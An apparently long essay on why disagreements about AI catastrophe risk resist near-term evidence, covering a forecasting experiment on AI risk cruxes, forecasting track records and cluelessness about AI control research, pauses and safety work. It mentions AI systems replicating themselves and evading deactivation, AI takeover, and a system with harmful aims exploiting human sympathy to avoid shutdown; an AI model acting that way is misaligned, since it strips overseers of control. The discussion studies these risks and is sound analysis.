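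No such experiment exists for an effect three hundred years from now. The longest trial that Bernard and colleagues used ran for 20 years. Historians know what followed some decisions made in the 1720s, but rarely what would have happened otherwise. To use those decisions as a past sample, we would also have to assume that early signs of success meant the same in 1726 as they do today. That assumption, comparability, failed between Riverside and three other places in California over nine years.

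Without a past sample, people have to assume how early outcomes relate to late ones. Suppose a trial shows that a policy raises some early indicator by one unit. Alice thinks each unit will make the world of 2326 better by 2, and Bob thinks each unit will make it worse by 1. They both accept the trial result but disagree about whether the policy does good.

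## Do people who disagree about AI risk expect to see different things soon?

They do to some extent, but few of them think the next few years will show who is right. The best evidence comes from a 2023 experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction. The institute asked people who disagreed about the risk from AI to find near-term questions whose answers would bring their views closer together. After two months, they had found none that would settle much of their disagreement.

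### Two months of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned. (The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025.) Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on world politics. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the numbers don't show how common either view is.

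The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year. For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued on a private forum and held fortnightly video calls in which each person summarised an opponent's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

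Neither group's estimates changed much. The median sceptic's probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI after the release of GPT-4, not because of anything the sceptics had said. The disagreement also went beyond whether a few people would survive a disaster. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, while the median sceptic gave 1%.

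### Scoring a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of a larger dispute. The participants and organisers proposed about 250 candidates. They turned the most promising into 33 questions that each person answered in about ten minutes and four that took about an hour, nearly all of them about events by 2030. For each question, participants gave the probability of a "yes" and their probability of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The organisers could then calculate the probability of catastrophe after a "no", because a person's present probability must be the average of the two, weighted by how likely each answer is.

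Suppose Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks it 35% likely that AI systems will copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030. If they do, her risk estimate will rise to 28%, and if they don't, it will fall to 15.7%. Write r for her present estimate, c for the probability of a yes, and r₁ and r₀ for her estimates after a yes and a no. Her expected gain in information is

c × D(r₁, r) + (1 − c) × D(r₀, r),

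where D(x, r) = x log(x/r) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − r)).

D measures how far a new probability is from an old one. Rosenberg and colleagues call the total "value of information", though it measures changes in belief, not improvements in decisions. They divide this total by the score of a perfect oracle that would tell Alice whether the catastrophe will happen. Her question scores 2.1% of that maximum, about as good as the concerned group's best questions. When each participant could pick the question that suited them best, the median score was 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

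A question can be informative for both sides without bringing them together, so the organisers also calculated how far each question would narrow the gap between every sceptic and every concerned participant. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar evaluator, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade deactivation. These are the forecasts of the median pair, to whom the report gives the names Blake and Yael:

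| | Now | If METR finds these abilities | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic): probability of catastrophe | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned): probability of catastrophe | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Blake thought the finding 15% likely and Yael 31.5%. Using a compromise of about 22%, Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to remove 5.35% of the disagreement, or about 1.2 of the 22.7 points. (The percentage comes from a logarithmic measure of disagreement. A plain average of the two gaps gives a narrowing of about 1.0 point.)

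Even this small narrowing depends on whose forecast one uses. At Blake's 15%, the average gap after the answer is 20.9 points. At Yael's 31.5%, it is still 22.7, so she expects no narrowing. This follows because a person with coherent probabilities cannot expect her own estimate to rise or fall on average. If two people also agree on how likely each answer is, neither can expect the average gap between them to shrink. People can therefore expect a near-term question to bring them closer only if they forecast it differently.

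The table also shows that the evidence would be weak. By Bayes's rule, Blake's numbers imply that the METR finding is only 1.1 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and Yael's imply 1.5 times. Blake would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 150 to reach Yael's present view.

Sceptics' forecasts have to be coherent too. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't also think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1% or above, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to 0.1%. One sceptic noticed a similar problem during the project. This forecaster had put the risk at one in 100 million, but estimated a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change that number, almost certainly upwards. The forecaster concluded that the number must already be too low and multiplied it by ten.

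The 5% figure is for one question. Nobody asked participants how they would react if several surprising things happened together, so the combined effect of all the evidence up to 2030 could be much larger. That combined effect is probably less than the sum of the separate effects, since many of the questions concern the same underlying development.

### What would change their minds?

The next table gives each group's median forecasts for some of the questions, all about events by 2030. Each number is a separate median, so the numbers in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other.

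| Event | Concerned: chance | Sceptics: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Sceptics: risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds the three abilities | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
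| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% | 26% / 21% | 0.20% / 0.10% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

The groups expected to see different things. The concerned participants gave the METR finding 25 times the probability that the sceptics did. But they nearly agreed on coding ability, and where they disagreed about an event, one group often thought it had little to do with catastrophe.

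For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If superforecasters did, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1%, while a change among alignment researchers would not affect it. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated such changes as signs that new evidence had appeared. That seems right, but it means these questions don't identify what the evidence would be.

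Participants sometimes disagreed about what an event would mean. When asked whether world output would grow by more than 15% in some year up to 2070, the median concerned participant gave a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%. The two groups' forecasts did not overlap, since the highest sceptic gave 11.2% and the lowest concerned participant 15%. But participants also disagreed about what such growth would imply. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, while others thought it would show that people had learned to control it. Similarly, in the earlier example of the nuclear inspectors, people agreed on the record of residue but disagreed about what had produced it.

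I wouldn't rely heavily on any single number in the table. Each group had only 11 members, and most of the rankings could have been different with another 11. The participants also had little practice at conditional forecasts. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of catastrophe after two escalating disasters caused by AI was 37% when they spent ten minutes imagining such events, and 17% when they spent an hour on the same question.

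### Why did they still disagree?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations. One was that the participants had not understood each other, but in a closing survey most could state the other side's main arguments in terms that side would recognise. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that when the sceptics summarised the case for concern, they left out the concerned group's leading argument, that survival requires many things to go right.

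Different expectations for 2030, the second explanation, accounted for little of the gap, as the crux scores show. Different expectations about the longer term accounted for more. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (the median probability was 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). But the median year they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and perhaps a decision not to deploy the most powerful systems.

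The organisers also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in typical well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At some time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

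(These are separate medians too, which is why the sceptics' three periods add up to more than 30%.)

Over a thousand years, the groups' estimates look much closer, and many sceptics regarded their own as worryingly high. The estimates are closer partly because they cover a mixed list of disasters, including some on which the groups had never disagreed so much. The groups may still fear different ones. For AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, the median estimate was 12% in the concerned group and about 0.02% among the sceptics.

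The remaining explanation was a difference in outlook that went beyond AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that long theoretical arguments usually fail. The concerned participants thought more about what had happened to other large mammals after humans arrived. The two sides also disagreed about which outcome needed explaining. Sceptics listed the steps that would lead to extinction and multiplied their probabilities, while concerned participants did the same with the steps that would lead to survival. If there are five steps and each has a 50% chance, the first method puts the chance of extinction at about 3% and the second puts it at about 97%.

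One commenter on the institute's summary suggested that this came more from the positions themselves than from a difference in temperament. Anyone who predicts a break with the past has to argue for it at length, while a sceptic can point to the record. Another replied that this doesn't rescue the argument, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong whoever makes them. That is fair about long arguments in general, but it doesn't settle how to count the steps in this one, since both sides could treat their own conclusion as the default.

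### The questions so far

Most of the questions run until 2030, but one appears to have been answered yes early. The question was whether, by then, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the remaining problems on David Hilbert's list of 1900, or one of the remaining Millennium Prize problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists, was made with AI in November 2026. A formal yes requires a panel to find that AI supplied the key pieces.

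The sceptics had given this event twice the probability that the concerned group did, so they forecast this question better. Although the event is a famous achievement in mathematics, it hardly matters to the larger dispute. By the groups' own figures, a yes puts the median concerned participant's estimate of the risk at 20% instead of 23.8%, and the median sceptic's at 0.12% instead of 0.10%.

AI forecasting has also improved quickly. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the institute announced in July that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. By November, AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on traditional questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). The crux can't formally resolve until a contest against ten superforecasters in 2030, but the concerned group's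 33% now looks better than the sceptics' 19%.

The METR question can't resolve to "no" until the end of 2030. Only that answer would make Yael less worried, and Rosenberg and colleagues expect it to account for all of the narrowing in her disagreement with Blake. Anyone who has to decide before then won't have that evidence.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both took the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously, published a long conversation about how abruptly AI would transform the world. They agreed that AI would keep improving and eventually become far more capable than people. They spent part of the conversation looking for something to bet on, but suspected that they would also agree about most of what would happen in the near future.

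Christiano expected the economy to speed up visibly before the most powerful systems arrived. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky thought AI might have only modest economic effects until some system crossed a threshold and pulled far ahead.

Ordinary growth and steadily better AI fit both views. A four-year doubling, which means growth of about 19% a year, would be strong evidence for Christiano. Its absence would be only weak evidence for Yudkowsky until very powerful AI exists, because Christiano doesn't expect growth to accelerate long before then. If Yudkowsky is right, the decisive evidence comes with the jump itself, when it may be too late to prepare. Like the growth curves that look alike early on, the two views are nearly equivalent up to some date, and evidence may not distinguish them early enough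 to be useful.

Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one near-term disagreement, over whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16% chance and Christiano less than 8%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. That result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by at least two to one, so someone who had thought Christiano's view three times as probable as Yudkowsky's could now think it at most one and a half times as probable. Even that may be too large a change, because a person can misjudge how hard olympiad problems are for AI and still be right about how the world economy will respond to AI.

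### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

In November 2025, members of two other opposing teams issued a joint statement of what they had in common. One team, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, had published *AI 2027* that April, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. The other, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had published *AI as Normal Technology* the same month, an essay that compares AI to electricity and the internet, which spread through the economy gradually.

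They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", roughly the kind of system *AI 2027* describes. They also agreed that such a system would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the near future. They expected AI to saturate most existing benchmarks soon, though it might still fail at mundane tasks. They thought that AI would matter at least as much as the internet, that nobody had solved how to align it with human intentions, and that governments should watch for a secret, runaway acceleration of AI research. They disagreed about whether strong AGI was likely to come soon and how quickly its effects would spread.

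Since then AI has matched skilled forecasters and proved major theorems. Both teams had expected AI to keep beating tests, so these results barely favor either one. Measuring how much AI speeds up the work of the people who use it, especially AI researchers, would distinguish them better. When the AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, graded its predictions for 2025, the one about this "uplift" scored badly. The low score surprised one reader, who had personally seen more progress than expected.

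The dispute is largely about dates, so the passing of time is evidence. Suppose one person gives strong AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and another gives it 5%. Its arrival by then would favour the first person by ten to one, while its absence would favour the second by only 1.9 to one. The two views are therefore far from equivalent, even over a few years, but evidence for the second view builds slowly as years pass without strong AGI.

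### Does a good record carry over to 2100?

Although we can't yet test forecasts about 2100, we can ask who has been right so far. The Forecasting Research Institute could check this using an earlier tournament from 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute announced that 38 of these questions had resolved by mid-2025, and it gives the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

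Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so:

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

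These four results aren't independent, because faster progress in AI generally would have raised all of them. A single typical result favours the experts' forecasts by only about 2.5 to one, while the four together would favour them by about 65 to one if they were independent. The experts did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions.

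Accuracy also had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk. But the accuracy score combined questions about AI benchmarks with questions on unrelated topics, such as the price of hydrogen, so it could miss a correlation that exists only for the AI questions.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters again underestimated AI, and they and the general public did so the most. Experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Anyone who assumed that the leaders' six-month predictions would take six to 18 months would have done well. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow.

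Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI, a research group, scored a survey of forecasts in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, where the median was 20 points too low.

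These records weaken one argument for the sceptics. A commenter on the 2023 experiment argued that if the case for concern could not persuade smart people with a good predictive record, it was probably not good enough. But superforecasters built most of that record on questions about world politics, which stayed open for 214 days on average in one large project. Their forecasts have since been worst on AI.

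A better record of predicting AI progress is not enough reason to trust someone's forecasts of catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The rule did well because many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. That success doesn't make it a reliable guide to 2100, because the dispute is over whether things will change by then.

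A forecaster's near-term record is evidence about their long-term forecast to the extent that both depend on the same assumption. The sceptics believed that technology develops slowly, which lowered their forecasts for AI benchmarks and helped push their date for the displacement of humans out to 2450. The benchmark results are therefore some reason to bring that date forward. But the sceptics also doubted that an AI would want to kill everyone, or could, and results on MATH and MMLU don't test those doubts. Company leaders came closest in Todd's scoring, which is good evidence that they know how fast their models are improving, but much weaker evidence that they know what those models will do once people can no longer control them.

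## How can two views expect the same results from an AI intervention and disagree on whether it helps?

The sceptics and the concerned participants disagreed mostly about how likely a catastrophe is. People who agree about that can still disagree about the sign of a particular attempt to prevent one, meaning whether its total effect is good or bad compared with not acting. They may disagree even if they expect the attempt to have the same results over the next few years and the same effect on the chance of an AI takeover.

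### Old ladies and bednets

Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Greaves (2016, *Cluelessness*) begins with a small act, helping an old lady across the road. The helper gets home slightly later and delays other people on the way, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A few seconds' delay changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born, and everything that child and its descendants do is partly a result of the help. These effects do not fade over time, and they are unlikely to cancel out. If a million independent effects each add or subtract one unit of value with equal probability, the total will on average be about 800 units away from zero, far more than the old lady gained.

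Nobody can know, then, whether helping the lady leads to the better history. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless. For any story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. If we give the two stories equal probability, they cancel out in our expectations, though not in reality, and we can decide by the effects we foresee.

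This reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, that we should give possibilities equal probability when we have no evidence favouring any of them. Without limits, the principle gives contradictory probabilities. Someone who knows only that a book's cover is a single colour could give red a probability of 1/2, because the cover is either red or not, or 1/10, because she can think of ten colours. Greaves replies that the principle only needs limits, and that two mirror-image stories fall well within them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails.

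In a complex case, there are reasons to think that one action's unforeseeable effects will tend to be much better than another's, and different reasons to think they will tend to be much worse. These reasons are not symmetric, and it is unclear how to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that hands out insecticide-treated bednets. The nets prevent children from dying of malaria, and charity evaluators can estimate how many. But saving children also changes the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Foreign money for health care may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it.

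Two donors can therefore agree on how many deaths the nets will prevent and disagree about whether to pay for them. We can't assume the arguments for and against a larger population are equally strong just because neither side has won. Greaves tentatively suggests that a credal set, meaning a set of probability distributions, represents this uncertainty better than a single distribution. Some distributions in the set would then favour the donation and others would not.

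### Adding up the long-run effects

To see where two people part company, suppose that the long-run future will settle into one of several states. Let Vᵢ be the value of state i, and let Δpᵢ be its probability if we act minus its probability if we don't. If acting changes only which state comes about, and not how good each state is, the value of acting is

Δp₁V₁ + Δp₂V₂ + … + ΔpₘVₘ.

One of the states must occur, so the changes in probability add up to zero. An intervention can only move probability from some states to others, and it helps or harms depending on whether the states that gain probability are better than the states that lose it.

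Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, models long-run interventions similarly, as a change in the probability of one lasting state. He notes that this change can be negative, though nobody would choose a strategy for reaching a state if they thought it made that state less likely. The size of the change is also very uncertain. For $1 million spent on protecting humanity's survival, his cautious figure is two in 100 trillion, while another estimate he cites implies at least one in ten million, which is five million times as much. That uncertainty matters a great deal when comparing the intervention with vitamin supplements, but it does not affect whether the intervention helps or harms, as long as all the changes in probability grow or shrink in proportion.

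Anthony DiGiovanni has applied this kind of sum to research on AI control, which studies how people can use AI systems safely even if the systems have harmful aims. His 2025 example has four possible long-run states: AI systems with their own aims take over and settle space, benevolent humans do so, malevolent humans do so, or something else happens, such as a war that prevents anyone from leaving Earth. Suppose Alice and Bob hold two of the views he considers, with value measured in arbitrary units.

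| Long-run state | Change in probability | Value (Alice) | Contribution (Alice) | Value (Bob) | Contribution (Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 | 0.7 | −0.0140 |
| Benevolent human control | +0.010 | 2.0 | +0.0200 | 0.2 | +0.0020 |
| Malevolent human control | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
| Anything else | +0.009 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | | +0.0058 | | −0.0122 |

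Alice and Bob agree that the research makes an AI takeover two percentage points less likely, and they agree on how it changes the probability of every other outcome. They disagree only about how good a future under benevolent humans would be. The research has zero net expected value if that future is worth 1.42, so someone unsure which of their two figures is right should favour the research only if she gives Alice's at least a 68% chance.

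Bob's total is negative because he thinks an AI takeover would leave a future more than three times as good as one under benevolent humans. If both valued a takeover at zero instead of 0.7, both totals would be positive, +0.0198 for Alice and +0.0018 for Bob. Many people will find Bob's ranking bizarre. DiGiovanni allows it because humans might be philosophically stubborn, cooperate less than AI systems, or reflect less than AI systems do before fixing their values for good. He describes his figures as guesses. The example shows how much can depend on one of them, but it doesn't show how many reasonable people would agree with Bob.

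### Values, late causes and side effects

Alice and Bob give every long-run state the same probability, so finding out which one comes about would not favour either of them. They may disagree about what benevolent humans would actually build and about how good it would be. People living under benevolent humans could observe what they build, but nobody will if AI takes over. Suppose that Alice and Bob both expect a galaxy full of simple, contented lives, which Alice thinks splendid and Bob thinks nearly worthless. Their views then imply the same census, brain scans and diaries, and are observationally equivalent for all possible data, though an argument might still change Bob's mind.

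In DiGiovanni's second pair of views, people share the same values but disagree about what the research does. Both value an AI takeover at 0, benevolent human control at 0.6, malevolent human control at −0.1 and anything else at 0.5. Both expect the research to make benevolent control one percentage point more likely and malevolent control half a point more likely. On the first view, it also makes a takeover half a point less likely and other outcomes one point less likely, which raises expected value by 0.0005. On the second, it makes a takeover half a point *more* likely and other outcomes two points less likely, which lowers expected value by 0.0045. The research might make a takeover more likely if companies that adopt control measures become complacent, or if it helps them build more powerful systems sooner.

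The two views predict different chances of a takeover, but seeing whether one happens would barely help to choose between them. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 20% without the research. With the research, it is 19.5% on the first view and 20.5% on the second. If no takeover happens, that favours the first view by only 1.013 to one, and if one happens, that favours the second by 1.05 to one. A medical trial could detect a difference this small by following many thousands of patients, but here there is only one outcome to observe. Evidence about this dispute has to come from the steps between the research and the outcome, such as whether companies that adopt control measures become less cautious about what they release.

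Such evidence can arrive sooner when the disputed step comes earlier. If Alice and Bob disagree about whether companies will use the research, they can find out in a year or two. If they agree about that but disagree about how a company will behave once its systems are far more capable than people, they may learn the answer too late to use it. In Tremlett and DiGiovanni's *AMA* (2026), an online question session, DiGiovanni sees no reason to expect accuracy on near-term questions to carry over to the far future precisely enough to show whether an intervention does more good than harm. He thinks this would hold even if AI made people much better at forecasting a few years ahead.

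His third pair of views concerns side effects. On both views, the research makes a takeover 0.2 percentage points less likely. On the first, all of that probability goes to benevolent human control. On the second, only a fifth of it does, and the rest goes to other outcomes, perhaps because a race between countries leads to a war fought with new weapons. He values a takeover at 0.1, benevolent control at 0.6 and the other outcomes at −0.2, so the research changes expected value by +0.0010 on the first view and about −0.0003 on the second.

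On the second view, the programme achieves its goal and still makes the future worse. Someone who judged it only by the risk of a takeover would miss this harm, just as someone who looked only at test scores would miss the harm from the school drilling. Side effects can show up early. For example, a race between countries may be visible for years before it leads to a war. But people have to be looking for side effects, and they have to know how much of the race the programme caused.

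### Four disputes about AI

Real disputes combine these sources of disagreement in different ways. In each of the following four, both sides can expect the same early result.

| Intervention | Early result | Good story | Bad story | Evidence that could separate the stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early publicity about AI risk | More people take the risk seriously | They work on safety or regulate AI | They start companies that build dangerous AI sooner | How the companies began; available now |
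| Advocacy for digital minds | More people care how AI systems are treated | AI systems suffer less and cooperate with people | Sympathy helps AI systems escape control | Whether sympathisers oppose safety controls, within years; whether AI can suffer, perhaps never |
| A pause in development | Some companies stop training larger models | Safety researchers gain time | Less careful developers take the lead | Whether rivals stop too, during the pause |
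| Solving easily understood safety problems | AI systems misbehave less in familiar ways | Systems are safer when companies release them | Companies release them sooner, with obscure problems unsolved | Whether companies delay releases over known problems; available now |

Early publicity about AI risk is the oldest of these interventions, and its near-term results have been known for years. It drew researchers and money into AI safety, but people who worried about AI risk also helped found several of the leading AI companies. DiGiovanni suggests that their role in founding these companies could outweigh the benefits if safety is harder to advance than AI's abilities and fewer people want to work on it.

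Anyone can read how those companies began, but it is hard to know what would have happened without the publicity, including whether somebody else would have founded similar companies and how much later. Waiting doesn't answer these questions, so people can still disagree about whether an intervention helped or did harm long after they know its results. Even if they agreed that the publicity brought powerful AI forward by, say, three years, they would still have to decide how much harm that did.

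Advocacy for digital minds, meaning AI systems that may have experiences that matter morally, involves all three kinds of disagreement. If such systems can suffer, advocacy might prevent cruelty on an enormous scale, and systems that people treat well may be more willing to cooperate. But a system with harmful aims could exploit people's sympathy to avoid being shut down. For advocacy to cause this harm, the system must have harmful aims and need human help, and the advocacy must have made that help easier to get. The benefits also depend on the systems being able to suffer and on advocacy changing how people treat them.

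Surveys could show fairly soon whether people who sympathise with AI systems also oppose restrictions on them. If they mostly support both kindness and strict controls, sympathy is less likely to weaken those controls. The surveys would not settle whether a dangerous system would need anyone's sympathy, and there is no agreed test for whether an AI system can suffer.

Whether a pause in AI development helps depends on what rivals do. Suppose a careful company is ahead of a careless one, and the chance of an AI takeover is 20% without a pause. If both companies pause, safety researchers use the time to reduce the risk to 10%. If only the careful company pauses, the careless one overtakes it and the risk rises to 30%. Alice thinks the rival is 80% likely to pause too, so she expects a pause by the careful company to lower the risk to 14%. Bob thinks the rival is only 30% likely to pause, so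 he expects the risk to rise to 24%. Both expect the careful company to stop training larger models in the first year, but they disagree on whether the pause helps because Alice puts the rival's chance of pausing above 50% and Bob puts it below.

This disagreement is easier to resolve than the one about digital minds. Unless the rival trains its models in secret, Alice and Bob will find out what it does during the pause, perhaps early enough for the careful company to resume work. Other objections to a pause take longer to test. For example, if computer chips pile up while nobody is training larger models, progress might jump when the pause ends, and nobody could confirm this until it happened.

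In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it. Dai supposes that they are unlikely to allow the release of an AI system while a legible problem remains unsolved, but may release one without noticing its illegible problems. Dai argues that solving a legible problem therefore removes a reason to wait, which leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. The work might do harm even though everyone can see that it solved the problem it addressed.

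Suppose a legible problem adds two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe if a company releases a system without solving it. Suppose also that solving it now would bring the release forward by six months, during which researchers would otherwise have removed one point of risk from illegible problems. Let h be the probability that leaders would wait for a solution. If they would wait, the problem will be gone by the release in any case, so solving it now only costs time. If they would not, solving it now removes two points of risk and doesn't change the date. The expected reduction in risk, in percentage points, is therefore

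2(1 − h) − h = 2 − 3h.

The work reduces the expected risk if h is below two thirds and increases it if h is above. If Alice puts h at 30%, she expects the work to reduce the risk by 1.1 points, while Bob, who puts it at 90%, expects an increase of 0.7 points.

A commenter on Dai's essay doubted that leaders would wait, pointing out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving its chatbot, Grok. That is some evidence for a low h, although the leaders may not have thought the incident revealed a serious danger, and they might wait over something worse. Whenever a company finds a serious fault before a release, its response is further evidence. Of the disputed steps in the four disputes, this one is the easiest to check now.

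A low h would still leave two arguments unresolved. Another commenter thought that fixing visible problems often makes hidden ones worse, and gave the example of training AI systems on human ratings of their answers. Dai also discusses Paul Christiano's counterargument that researchers may need to solve problems in current systems to learn how to solve the obscure ones later. Both arguments concern how today's methods will affect more powerful systems, so the evidence will come later.

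Dai advises making illegible problems legible, which he argues is almost as good as solving them. *Problems I've tried to legibilize* lists some of his candidates, including the difficulty of winning an AI race while accepting safety constraints, and people's tendency to neglect risks when they are trying to do good. His argument also implies that a research programme on an obscure problem may be valuable until leaders understand the problem, and harmful afterwards if other obscure problems remain.

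### Have signs reversed before?

If people have often been confident that an intervention was good and then discovered a reason to think it was bad, we should perhaps expect more such discoveries. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill give the example of people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future. They would probably not have thought of science, and might have supported spreading Christianity by force. DiGiovanni (2026), in an essay also called *Cluelessness*, uses this history as part of his argument that we have no impartial reason to prefer any action to any other, meaning a reason that counts the effects on everyone, everywhere and at all times. His argument doesn't rule out other reasons for acting, such as honesty and compassion.

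In the question session, Ben West asked DiGiovanni for the clearest case he knew of in which people learned something new and moved from a narrow range of estimates on one side of zero to a narrow range on the other. West did not think the early publicity about AI risk qualified, because he believed most people involved had always thought it might do harm. In 2011, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had named the danger of drawing attention to a harmful idea, and West remembered someone telling him in 2015 that one AI safety organisation's publicity work was harmful for this reason.

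DiGiovanni's best candidate was persuading people to give up beef, which may lead them to eat chicken instead. It takes more than a hundred chickens to supply as much meat as one cow. He thought many people who cared about animals had gone from being confident that eating less beef was good to being confident that it was bad. West replied that he had known of this problem since his early days in effective altruism, the movement that tries to do as much good as possible with given resources. In his experience, people in the movement used to talk a lot about finding considerations that would overturn their priorities, but more recently they had mostly refined the priorities they had in 2016.

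DiGiovanni answered that West's standard was too strict. People's estimates about the far future usually span very wide ranges, so they can rarely move from one narrow range to another. If a new consideration moves the centre of a wide range from positive to negative, that is still evidence that the first verdict was fragile. He also distinguished between knowing vaguely that something could go wrong and knowing how. People may have known in general that publicity could be dangerous but given the danger too little weight because they could not picture the specific chain of events.

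West's memories are good evidence that some people had thought of these dangers, but not of how much weight most people gave them. In DiGiovanni's AI examples, some people have reversed their opinion, but nobody has measured the total effect to find out whether the first opinion or the second was right. The heart drugs that suppressed irregular beats and killed patients are a firmer example, because a trial counted the deaths. A list of reversals also doesn't show how common they are, because it leaves out the verdicts that have stood.

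Another participant in the session thought effective altruism was too young to supply the evidence and suggested looking back a thousand years, to cases like the alchemists who discovered gunpowder while seeking immortality and could not have imagined modern war. West thought such examples were less persuasive than they first appear, because research on how long historical events matter tends to find weaker effects than people expect. If he is right, well-meant actions may seldom do lasting harm or lasting good, and an intervention's foreseeable effects would count for more.

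### Can we rule out that the work does harm?

Greaves accepts that complex cluelessness is a real problem but does not think it defeats the case for working on AI risk. She and MacAskill wrote in 2021 that such work saves more than 0.001 lives per $100 on every probability distribution in any reasonable credal set. That threshold is one life per $100,000, about a thirtieth as many lives per dollar as Tarsney estimates for a good vitamin A programme. If every distribution in a person's set is above it, the work does good on all of them, even if they differ widely on how much.

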